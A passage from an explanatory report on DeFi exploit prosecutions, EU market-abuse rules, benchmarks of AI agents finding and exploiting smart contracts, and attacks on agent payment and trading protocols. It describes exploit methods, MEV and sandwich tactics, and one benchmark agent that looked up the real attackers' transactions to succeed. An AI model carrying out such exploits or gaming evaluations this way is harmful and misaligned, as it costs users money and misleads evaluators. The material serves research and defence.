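The second part is less convincing. Mango didn't require Eisenberg to state what his collateral was worth, but it valued that collateral using a price that his own purchases had raised more than tenfold. A borrower who paid an appraiser to overstate the value of a house could hardly defend himself by saying that the bank had relied on the appraisal. But Eisenberg's purchases were real, and he paid the prices that the oracle reported, so a prosecutor has to show that buying a token can itself be a false statement about its value.

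### The wrong district

Subramanian treated the two commodities counts differently. He found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Eisenberg meant to manipulate prices, but vacated these convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The US Constitution gives defendants the right to a trial in the district where the crime took place, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico.

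*Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm Venable, describes two attempts to connect the trades to New York. One exchange where Eisenberg bought MNGO used a vendor, HD Consulting, whose Manhattan staff helped identify the manipulation. A Mango investor in Poughkeepsie, which is in the same court district as Manhattan, had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge held that neither fact placed an essential part of the offenses in the district. Both facts concern how other people responded to the scheme or were harmed by it, and Eisenberg carried it out elsewhere.

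Prosecutors of DeFi cases will face this venue problem again. A permissionless protocol can have users in every district, and its computers may be anywhere. If a user's loss is not enough to establish venue, prosecutors may have to find out where an anonymous trader was when he made the trades before they know which court can try him.

An acquittal normally ends a case, but the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that the government may retry a defendant whose conviction was vacated because the trial took place in the wrong district. According to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025), the Mango Markets ruling left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute the two counts again.

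The "code is law" defense therefore did not defeat the manipulation charges. In a traditional price manipulation case, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant could influence a price, meant to do so, and caused the price to become artificial, but not that he submitted false information to the protocol that later used the price. Mango's rules also could hardly have authorized Eisenberg's purchases, because he made them on three other exchanges, where other people were trading at the prices he had distorted.

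### The government's appeal

In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that Subramanian had ignored critical evidence and read the law too narrowly. They cited the ordinary meaning of "borrow", which includes an intention to repay, and Mango's user guide. According to DL News, the guide said borrowers had to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio", a measure of how well their assets covered their debts, above zero until they repaid.

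The guide is probably the government's best evidence because it is published and describes borrowing as a debt. It can also be read as an operating manual, in which "must" means that Mango will liquidate an account whose ratio falls too low. However, an appeals court reviewing an acquittal of this kind has to interpret the evidence in favor of the jury's verdict. Prosecutors need to show only that a reasonable jury could have understood "borrow" as a promise to repay and found that Eisenberg did not intend to keep it.

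Prosecutors also argue in the brief that fraud doesn't require a formal contract, since courts routinely uphold convictions of people who used informal promises to attract investments. They compare Mango's code with the programs that banks use to approve loans and brokers use to approve trades. They add that humans also controlled Mango's code and paused it in response to the exploit. This answers the claim that nobody could control the platform, but it does little to show that Eisenberg made a false statement.

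If the government wins on wire fraud, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without another trial. As of early December 2026, the appeal appears to be undecided. Eisenberg is serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which was discovered when he was arrested over the exploit.

### Two fields set to zero

The Peraire-Buenos faced charges of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Their jury heard three weeks of evidence in 2025 but could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial that November. 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says that jurors told the judge about severe emotional strain and tears during their deliberations. On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers of every charge.

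The alleged lie was in the block header that their validator signed and returned to the relay, the service holding the bots' trades. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the validator had set two important header fields to zero. The relay's software did not check those fields and released the contents of the block. Clarke ruled that the false data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and was therefore immaterial.

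The false fields did not persuade the relay to send the block's valuable contents, because it would also have sent them in return for a correct header. The plan depended on the false fields because they made the header invalid, so the rest of the network rejected the relay's block and left the brothers' replacement without a competitor. The computers that rejected the block were not fooled either, since they had detected the error.

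Chowdhary's summary of the reasoning, that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material, is slightly too broad. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that prosecutors in federal fraud cases need not prove that the victim relied on the lie, only that the lie was capable of influencing the decision. A forged pay slip would be material even if a suspicious bank clerk saw through it. By contrast, the relay's software never checked the two fields, so no value in them could have changed its response.

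Clarke looked at how the program behaved and did not rest the decision on the idea that a program has no beliefs. Under that approach, a false message that causes software to release money could still be fraud.

### An environment without terms of use

Prosecutors had also accused the brothers of luring the bots with bait transactions. The Jerusalem Post reports that Clarke found no misrepresentation in these transactions and noted that they "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

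A market's rules affect what an order implies. US law forbids traders on futures exchanges from placing orders they intend to cancel, a practice called spoofing, so other traders can take an order as a sign that someone is willing to trade. In *United States v. Vorley* (2022), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the wire fraud convictions of two traders who had placed deceptive orders for precious metals futures, because the orders implied an intention to trade that the men did not have. Ethereum has no equivalent rule. Bots routinely replace their own pending transactions, so a transaction in the mempool is weak evidence that its sender wants it to run.

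Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". In the industry, "trustless" means that participants don't need to trust each other. She accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, the software through which validators receive blocks from specialist builders, but held that this did not make it fraud. The network penalizes a validator for signing two headers for the same slot, so one published rule did forbid part of the plan. But the penalty applies whether or not the validator deceives anybody, so breaking the rule is not the same as lying.

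This reasoning is arguably circular. People on Ethereum behave ruthlessly partly because nobody stops them, and if courts then treat that behavior as normal, nobody ever will. That is some reason to make new rules, but a weaker reason to convict two people in what prosecutors acknowledged was the first case of its kind, when a legislature could forbid the conduct in advance.

Clarke considered only whether the trial evidence, interpreted as favorably to the government as possible, could support the charges. She wrote that the court was not judging the morality of what the brothers did, or whether they had committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged. She did not rule that MEV exploits are legal. The money laundering charge failed because it depended on the proceeds of the alleged fraud.

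Anton's lawyer, Daniel Marx, said that the prosecution stemmed from a fundamental misunderstanding of decentralized networks. Prosecutors can't appeal Clarke's decision to acquit the brothers. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government may not appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would mean a second trial. Eisenberg's jury, by contrast, had reached a verdict that an appeals court could restore. Clarke's ruling, which bears more directly on MEV than the Eisenberg ruling, is therefore final for the brothers, but it doesn't bind any other judge.

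Its reasoning would also help people who run sandwich bots. A sandwich bot sends its victim no message, and its two trades are a real purchase and a real sale. If the brothers made no false statement to the bots, the bots don't usually seem to make one to ordinary traders either.

### Charges that don't depend on a lie

Prosecutors in Brooklyn have taken a broader approach to Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematician. An indictment unsealed in February 2025 accuses him of taking about $16.5 million from Indexed Finance in October 2021 and about $48.8 million from KyberSwap in November 2023. Indexed Finance ran pools that tracked baskets of tokens, and KyberSwap was a group of automated market makers. According to the indictment, he borrowed large amounts of cryptocurrency and made trades that he knew would cause the contracts to miscalculate. He was at large when prosecutors announced the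 charges, and the case has not gone to trial.

The wire fraud charge faces the same difficulty as the two Manhattan cases. Prosecutors call the trades deceptive, but Medjedovic can reply that he sent valid orders and that the contracts' own code did the arithmetic. It may help prosecutors that the contracts acted on the trades, whereas the relay ignored the false fields in the Peraire-Buenos' header. But prosecutors would still have to identify something false that Medjedovic communicated through the trades.

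The indictment also charges Medjedovic with unauthorized damage to a protected computer. Under the relevant US statute, damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program, and prosecutors don't have to prove a false statement. Medjedovic could argue that a permissionless contract authorizes everyone to use it and that this one ran exactly as written. Prosecutors could answer that permission to trade with a contract does not include permission to corrupt its accounts. A court would then have to decide whether a contract is damaged when it follows its code to an absurd result, a question close to the "code is law" dispute.

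A third charge, attempted extortion, is stronger. Prosecutors say that after the KyberSwap exploit, Medjedovic offered to return about half of the assets in exchange for control of the protocol and the organization that governed it. Even someone who thinks all his trades were lawful could object to this demand. He also faces two money laundering charges.

Brooklyn and Manhattan are in different court districts but share an appeals court. If that court ruled in Eisenberg's case on what counts as a false statement, its ruling would bind the judge who tries Medjedovic.

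### European rules on manipulation

European law can prohibit some of this conduct even when the trader made no false statement. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has prohibited insider dealing and market manipulation in crypto-assets since 30 December 2024. Manipulation includes trading that sets a price at an abnormal or artificial level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons. The prohibition covers assets that someone has listed, or asked to list, on a regulated trading platform, even when the trade happens elsewhere. It can therefore apply to a purchase of ETH in an automated market maker.

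MiCA also requires firms that professionally arrange or execute crypto trades to report suspected market abuse. They must consider how the blockchain itself works, including how the network agrees on new blocks (its consensus mechanism). The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps write the detailed rules, gave MEV as an example in a 2024 consultation, describing a miner or validator who reorders transactions to front-run someone else's.

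ESMA has not declared every form of MEV to be market abuse. Its paper *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) discusses the benefits of arbitrage and liquidation as well as the harm front-running and sandwiching do to users. The exception for legitimate reasons could protect an arbitrageur, who moves a wrong price toward the wider market price. A sandwicher would have more trouble giving a legitimate reason, because sandwiching pushes the price away from the market price just before the victim buys.

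The ban on insider dealing applies less clearly to sandwiching, because inside information is by definition not public and anyone can read the mempool. MiCA also counts a client's pending orders as inside information when the person who knows about them is executing orders for clients. A private channel that leaked a customer's trade to a sandwich bot might therefore break the rule, but a bot that found the same trade in the mempool probably would not.

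Enforcing MiCA will be harder than interpreting it. The regulation does not cover services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary, so there may be no firm with a duty to report. It is also unclear whether a validator or builder arranges transactions "professionally" in the reporting rule's sense. A regulator that recognizes a sandwich attack on the public record still has to find out who owns the bot.

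### What written terms would change

Both American judges pointed to the lack of terms, so protocols could respond by writing some. A lending platform could require each borrower to promise to repay and confirm that they have not manipulated the price of their collateral. Someone who made that promise while planning to keep the money would be lying about their intentions, which was the element missing from the case against Eisenberg. A relay could similarly require validators to promise not to use a block's contents to replace it.

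Terms on a website may not be enough, because anyone can call a smart contract directly and many users are programs, such as trading bots and AI agents, whose owners may never open the page. Developers could instead write the contract to run only after it receives a signed copy of the promise. Even then, an anonymous signer has little to lose by breaking it, and a request may arrive through several other contracts, which makes it harder to tell who promised what to whom.

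Breaking a protocol's terms should not always be a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a reading of the main federal computer crime law partly because it would have criminalized trivial violations of workplace or website rules. If a protocol's terms prohibited "unfair" trades, its developers could decide after each large loss who had committed an offense. A specific promise avoids much of this problem because traders can see in advance what would break it. Civil courts can also order people to return money without a criminal conviction and under a lower standard of proof. The US derivatives and securities regulators both filed civil cases against Eisenberg in January 2023.

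Terms and fraud law are most useful where a program acts on a statement it cannot verify, such as a price report or a notice that tokens have left another network. An intruder who forges either one makes a false statement that causes the contract to pay out. If a relay verifies every field of a header, it rejects a false header and nobody loses money. If it ignores a field, a false entry in that field is immaterial under Clarke's ruling.

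This creates an awkward choice for designers who want to avoid trusting anyone. Mango measured the value of its users' collateral instead of asking them to declare it, which later helped Eisenberg's defense. If Mango had asked him for a fair value and relied on his answer when lending, cheating would have been easier, but prosecutors would have had a false statement to show the jury.

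## AI systems that find and carry out exploits

Bots carried out many of the exploits described so far, but people usually found the opportunities and wrote the bots. Researchers have begun to measure how much of that work AI agents can do. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, here by reading a contract's code and trying out transactions. Smart contracts suit this research because researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood just before a real exploit, run an agent on the copy and count the money the agent extracts.

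### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test they built in research programs run by MATS and the AI company Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, and leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or tricking people. The agent receives the contract's source code and has an hour to make a profit on a copy of the blockchain. It starts with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, so it hardly ever lacks capital. Each model gets eight attempts per contract, and the best one counts.

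Together, ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51 percent, and took $550.1 million in simulated money. But people had written about many of these exploits online, and the models may have reproduced some from their training data. A stricter test used only the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, taking up to $4.6 million. The best models of a year earlier had managed 2 percent, worth about $5,000.

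Xiao and colleagues calculate that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months, but that rate is fragile because two contracts account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. On one of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw, but Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million because Opus 4.5 exploited it in more of the affected pools.

An agent in these tests already knows the contract has a flaw. To test agents without that knowledge, the team ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 once on each of 2,849 recent BNB Smart Chain contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or about eight cents per contract. A real attacker might have earned less, since bots copy profitable transactions they see in the mempool.

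An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by one of the flaws. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. No evidence shows whether that attacker had help from AI. A blockchain records a transaction but not how its sender found the opportunity, so the public record alone can rarely show whether AI was involved.

### Conflicting results in 2026

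Results from the next major test suggested rapid progress. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark, developed with Paradigm, of 117 flaws from 40 security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on the exploit tasks, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 percent. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the benchmark and found that at least four of the flaws labeled "high severity" were not exploitable in practice.

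In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) suspected that the models had seen many of the audit reports in training. The team, which has ties to the security firm BlockSec, collected 22 real incidents that happened after every model it tested had been released. The best agent identified 65 percent of the flaws. Five agents tried to exploit all 22 contracts, but none made a profit on any.

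About two months later, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite. Anthropic ran an updated SCONE-bench on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Among Anthropic's recent models, revenue doubled every 0.7 months. The $35 million can't be compared directly with the earlier $4.6 million because the contracts are different.

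Better models can explain only part of the jump from none to all. Opus 4.5 had already exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in the original SCONE-bench, yet Peng and colleagues' agents, which were from the same period or later, exploited none. Their test was harder in some ways because the agents had to gather data from the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, whereas SCONE-bench supplied code, balances and ample money. Reports of success rates for AI exploitation therefore need to state what the agent was given.

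CyberChainBench, the collection of 541 real incidents by Huang and colleagues, makes this easier to see because it tests three tasks separately:

| Task | Information supplied | Best overall agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The contract's address and the state of the blockchain | 37.5% |
| Exploit the flaw | Also the type of flaw and the function containing it | 43.7% |
| Repair the flaw | Also the record of the real attack | 23.4% |

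The exploit score is the average share of the real attacker's profit that the agent captured, up to 100 percent. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million across 200 cases at a cost of $2.39 per case. Memory of past incidents probably helped agents find flaws. Opus 4.7 scored 36.3 percent at finding flaws in incidents before 2025 and 20.9 percent in later ones, while its exploit score fell only from 44.9 to 38.8 percent.

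All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which are probably better at exploiting contracts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges on ordinary software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Coding errors and exploits of incentives

Most of the flaws in these tests are coding errors. Price manipulation accounts for 23 percent of the cases in CyberChainBench, and the rest involve faulty arithmetic, missing permission checks, unchecked inputs or reentrancy. Both flaws found in the scan of 2,849 contracts were also coding errors. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate rewards also paid them out. The other contract did not check who was collecting its fees.

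Exploiting a contract that works as its designers intended takes a different skill, which is finding a sequence of trades that earns more than it costs, often across several protocols. The clearest evidence comes from *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, published in April 2026 by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency. Park and Gleason tested an agent using GPT-5.4 on 20 past cases of price manipulation on Ethereum. The agent seemed to succeed in half of them, but they found that it had looked up the real attackers' transactions. Without access to later data, it succeeded in two.

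Park and Gleason then gave the agent general guidance based on the same 20 incidents, and it succeeded in 14. This is closer to an upper limit than a fair estimate, since the guidance covered every type of weakness in the test. In the other six, the agent identified the weakness but could not exploit it profitably. Sometimes it missed a necessary step, and other times it had the right plan but underestimated the profit and gave up. It persisted more often when the researchers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100. *EvoPoC* (2026) found a similar result in another price manipulation case, where a model recognized the weakness in all five attempts but never produced a working exploit.

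This gap may already be closing. Mythos Preview's perfect score came a month after Park and Gleason's results, although Cheng and colleagues do not say how many of the 12 exploits relied on prices or incentives. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5 percent on medium-difficulty cases, which typically involve flash loans or several steps, and 39.8 percent on easy ones. It had been told the location and type of each flaw. With that much help, agents can carry out at least some exploits that require several financial steps.

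The evidence does not yet cover exploits that unfold over time or depend on how other people react. Nearly every case in CyberChainBench fits in a single transaction, and EVMbench leaves out behavior that depends on precise timing. Neither benchmark would capture the day's wait before the attack on Beanstalk or the nine months of buying before the one on Venus. Tests built from past incidents start from exploits that human attackers have already discovered, so they can't show how often an agent would think of a new way to combine sound contracts.

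### Bots written by AI

MEV, the profit from ordering transactions, is a useful test of the second kind of exploit because a sandwich attack needs no coding error. In *EVAGE*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built cooperating AI agents that write MEV bots. The agents write and test each bot beforehand. The bot, an ordinary program, then chooses the trades, because language models respond too slowly to compete for opportunities that may vanish within moments. On simple pools, most of the bots could plan a trade within 10 milliseconds. The slowest strategy, on a more complex exchange, sometimes needed more than half a second.

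Using GPT-5.4, the system reproduced six known strategies from technical papers, though human experts checked the code. It also produced five variants and adapted strategies to other exchanges and two other blockchains, for less than $60 in model fees. Wen and colleagues tested the bots on more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of three blockchains. They report that the variants increased revenue by a factor of 1.02 to 15.97, mostly by choosing better trade sizes.

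These revenues are upper bounds because the replay assumed unlimited capital, no rival bots and no payments to block builders. Those payments can take most of a searcher's revenue. In one strategy, the trades that earned at least 10 ETH required an average of 4,259 ETH in capital.

Some of the reported profit may not exist. In the paper's main example, a bot buys 733 ETH for 1.9 million USDC just after someone else's large sale. Wen and colleagues report a gain of 71 ETH, about seven times what the older strategy earned. But almost all of this gain comes from the difference between two exchange rates. They value the USDC at a daily rate of about 2,876 per ETH, while the pool's price just before the sale was about 2,596. At the pool's price, the bot would have made a small loss, and the older strategy would have gained a little under one ETH.

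EVAGE therefore provides stronger evidence that AI can write working bots cheaply than that those bots would earn large profits. Wen and colleagues hope that cheaper bots will let small searchers compete with the few firms that dominate MEV. But small searchers would still need capital and fast connections, and more competition would shift more of the profit to whoever controls the block. Traders on new blockchains might notice the change first, since bots could arrive there sooner.

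### Cheaper attacks and cheaper audits

The scan of 2,849 contracts barely broke even, so halving its cost would have made the profit from the same two discoveries about nine times as large. Costs are falling quickly. Xiao and colleagues found that the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70 percent over four generations of Claude. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6 percent on exploits at $0.37 per case, while Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 percent at $4.45.

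When searching for exploits costs less, smaller targets become worth attacking. An expert might not spend days studying a contract that could yield $1,800, but an agent can check thousands of such contracts at little cost. Xiao and colleagues found that the complexity of a contract's code had almost no relationship to the money lost in an exploit, and that the amount the contract held mattered much more. The first half of 2026 had a record number of hacks, while DeFi exploit losses were well below their peak. This would fit a shift toward smaller targets, but it doesn't show that AI caused the shift.

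Developers can use the same agents before deploying a contract. They have an advantage then because they need to check only their own code and can fix it before any money is at risk. Peng and colleagues report that all or nearly all of their agents detected the flaws behind six of the 22 real incidents, so a cheap scan might have prevented those losses. But the best agent in their wider test found only 47.5 percent of the flaws, and an attacker needs just one that the developer has missed. The test also did not penalize false alarms, which waste developers' time.

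Peng and colleagues recommend that agents look for common mistakes first and that human auditors then examine how the protocol works as a whole. BlockSec sells security services, so it has an interest in this advice, but other results support it. In EVMbench, hints from people raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent, though skilled attackers can provide hints too. Other automated tools also often miss flaws in economic logic. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) reports that searching compiled code for suspicious patterns detected only 38.5 and 44.4 percent of the flaws in two such categories.

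Once a contract is in use, the advantage shifts toward attackers, because they can examine it again with every new model while its developers may be unable to change it. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench were designed to let developers replace the code. Writing a good replacement is also difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks, but only 1.1 percent of the repairs did so while letting legitimate transactions through. Disabling a function may be useful in an emergency, but users still need a working contract.

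If nobody can change the code, the developers can warn users to withdraw, although a public warning also alerts attackers. Someone can also take the money before an attacker does and return it, as the volunteer did after the SCONE-bench scan. The researchers had tried to contact the developers in both cases, but one team did not reply and the researchers found no way to reach the other.

Developers need to keep checking a protocol after deployment for flaws that depend on prices or on other contracts. Each test costs a few dollars, so they could afford to run one every day against current conditions. Attackers can afford the same tests and don't need anyone's approval to act on the results.

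## Payment and trading protocols for AI agents, and attacks on them

AI agents are also starting to buy and trade for users. An agent asked to buy data, book a flight or trade tokens deals with sellers, payment services and other agents. It can lose the user's money in the same three ways a DeFi user can lose money, although an attacker will often find it easier to manipulate the text an agent reads than a market price.

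### Request, authorization and settlement

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for online payments and that hardly anyone used, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Card fees made very small payments uneconomic, and cheaper blockchains have since removed that obstacle. Suppose an agent needs a weather record that costs one cent:

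1. The agent requests the record from a web server.
2. The server replies with the price and the account to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization to pay that amount, usually in a dollar token such as USDC.
4. The server checks the authorization, often through a service called a facilitator, which also submits the transfer to a blockchain.
5. The server delivers the record.

The foundation behind the Stellar blockchain notes that the agent needs no account or subscription with the seller. This makes x402 close to a permissionless protocol.

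A payment can still fail after the server has done the work, or go through even though the service fails. In *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted the official x402 software on a local test blockchain. By default, the server checked the authorization, did the work and then collected the money. In both cases where collection was disrupted, the server did the work unpaid and the agent got no reply. Collecting the money first solved this, but in two other cases the agent then paid for a service that failed. A token swap avoids the problem because both transfers are part of one atomic transaction, but a blockchain cannot undo or complete work on a web server.

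A valid x402 authorization shows that the agent's account agreed to pay, but not that the user wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may spend or agree to for its user. In the original design, a user who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If she will be away, she signs one beforehand that describes what she wants and sets limits, such as two concert tickets for at most $200. The seller and the payment company can check her signature if anyone disputes the purchase. AP2 works with cards as well as x402. Google handed it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online sign-in, in April 2026.

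Approving every purchase would defeat the purpose of small payments. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* calculates that each confirmation costs someone whose time is worth $25 an hour between 3 and 10 cents, which is more than a one-cent request itself. A user who instead signs a mandate in advance is in much the same position as a depositor in a lending contract, because other people's later actions help determine what her consent costs her.

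### How much agents pay

Large companies have prepared for agents to make many payments, although agents still spend little. The x402 Foundation, which now oversees the x402 protocol, began work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026).

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about 198.9 million x402 payments on Base, Solana and Polygon, worth roughly $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. Hodge concludes that most of the volume did not come from agents and that much of it was not commerce at all. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also warn against using the number of payments to measure adoption, because interested parties can manufacture payments. Anyone can do this by opening two accounts and sending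 money between them.

Total x402 payment volume can be misleading. The data company Bitquery counted $2.6 billion in payments in August 2026, but almost 90% of that passed through a single contract that moves tokens between blockchains. Agents on Base and Polygon made about 70% of the payments by number, but spent only around $57,000 in total, or less than half a cent per payment.

Because so little money is at stake, most of the evidence about attacks on agents that make payments comes from experiments and models. Few of the results below describe actual losses.

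### Who sees an agent's intention first

An AI agent reveals its plan earlier and to more parties than a DeFi trader, who usually reveals hers when she submits a transaction. The company that runs the model receives the user's request, search services receive the agent's queries, and sellers receive its questions. In an x402 purchase, the server and perhaps a facilitator hold a signed authorization before any transfer reaches the blockchain.

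An observer gains almost nothing from seeing a one-cent payment at a posted price early. Early information is more valuable when the agent is negotiating, since a seller who learns the user's budget can ask for all of it, and when the agent is trading. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) considers agents that buy a token on one blockchain and sell it on another where the price is higher. If the agent must first move the token across a bridge, the transfer is public on the first blockchain before the token arrives on the second. Earlier research cited in the paper found that trades that use a bridge take 242 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for traders who already hold tokens on both blockchains. An observer can use those four minutes to trade ahead of the agent.

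Ye and colleagues also argue that an agent may give itself away before it does anything. In their model, the agent chooses the size of its trade, x, as follows:

x = p(μ − p) / (λσ²)

Here p is the agent's buying price, μ is the selling price it expects, σ² is the variance of that selling price, and λ is the developer's setting for how strongly the agent avoids risk. The agent trades more when the price gap is large and less when the selling price is uncertain. An observer can estimate everything except λ from public data, and can probably work out λ from a few past trades. If the agent also checks prices at regular intervals, its next trade is easy to predict.

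They tested this in a simulation. An agent traded about once every ten periods, and an attacker who had seen its last 20 trades predicted when it would trade next and between which blockchains. The attacker's method was crude, relying on the median interval and the most common route. Ye and colleagues then added increasing amounts of randomness to the agent's timing, trade size and route, running 30 trials at each level:

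| Randomness (0 to 1) | Timing predicted | Route predicted | Both predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 83.5% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 42.9% | 68.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 25.6% | 31.4% | 7.6% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that moderate randomness, between 0.4 and 0.6, cuts exposure to MEV by more than half for a modest loss of profit. The simulation supports a narrower claim, because it measured how often the attacker guessed correctly, not how much money the agent lost.

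The two can differ a great deal. In the earlier example pool, sandwiching a 10,000 USDC purchase earned about 950 USDC, less about 60 in fees. Suppose the attacker has to buy before knowing whether the agent will trade. If the agent doesn't trade and the attacker can sell straight back, the wrong guess costs only the 60 USDC in fees. Guessing is then profitable on average if the chance of being right is above about 6 percent, so even the most random agent in the table would be worth attacking. If other traders correct the price before the attacker can sell, a wrong guess costs around 500 USDC and the attacker needs to be right more than a third of the time, which would still make an agent at level 0.4 a good target.

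Predicting an agent's trades matters most when they are hidden, since a sandwich attacker who can read the mempool doesn't need to guess. A predictable agent could lose some of the protection of a private channel, because attackers can infer its hidden trades from its habits.

The simulated agent, however, followed a fixed rule, as ordinary trading bots do, and used no language model. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, notes that language models can give different answers to the same input, which might make agents built on them harder to predict than ordinary bots. But thousands of users may run the same model with similar instructions, and an attacker could study one copy to learn about the rest.

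### The advantage of answering first

Order also matters when agents shop, even if no blockchain is involved. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

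The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

U = V · F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V is what a satisfactory purchase is worth to her, set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $10 on average, V is $20, so a complete order for $9 gives her 20 − 9 = 11. The same order at a restaurant without the live music she asked for gives her −9, because F is 0.

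When given the three best-matching businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers by asking businesses about prices and amenities that the listings left out. Being able to ask such questions is the main attraction of having agents on both sides.

But every model strongly preferred the first offer. First offers won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and third offers hardly ever won. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, chose the first one 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and warn that businesses would gain more by investing in speed than in quality or lower prices.

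That warning depends on agents accepting a worse offer because it came sooner. If the three offers were equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first. A related test examined whether agents favor businesses at the top of a list. The three businesses were identical, and most of the leading models showed little preference.

The stronger evidence of harm is that returning 100 search results instead of three lowered customers' total utility by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the extra businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents received more poor offers early on and accepted them, though the long lists may have confused some models. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer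 ones may shop more carefully.

An agent's preference for early offers gives power to whoever delivers the messages. A marketplace could sell faster delivery to businesses, as block builders sell places in a block, and the customer would see only that her agent had bought something suitable. In DeFi, she could at least look up the transaction order afterwards.

### A task passed along a chain of agents

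Agents can combine services as freely as smart contracts combine each other's functions. Suppose a user asks her agent to spend up to $50 on a report that compares suppliers' current prices:

1. Her agent finds a research agent in a public registry, agrees on $40 and puts the money in an escrow contract.
2. The research agent pays a data agent $5 for a price list.
3. The data agent sends a genuine list that is a year old.
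4. The research agent writes a clear report from the list.
5. An evaluator agent checks that the report is complete and well written, and approves it.
6. The escrow contract pays the research agent.

The report is useless, yet every agent stayed within its permissions. The purchase was within the user's budget, the registry correctly identified the research agent, the data agent sold what it had described as a price list, and the contract paid only after an authorized approval. The user cared about whether the prices were current, but nobody checked. A data agent that notices this can profit by selling the cheapest list that anyone will accept.

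Sun, Xiong and colleagues study this kind of failure. They use the term "guarantee closure" for a workflow in which every assurance the task requires is established, and every later decision that depends on an assurance takes it into account. A registry can confirm who a provider is without showing that it can do the work. Even if someone verifies the work properly, the payment contract may not use the result.

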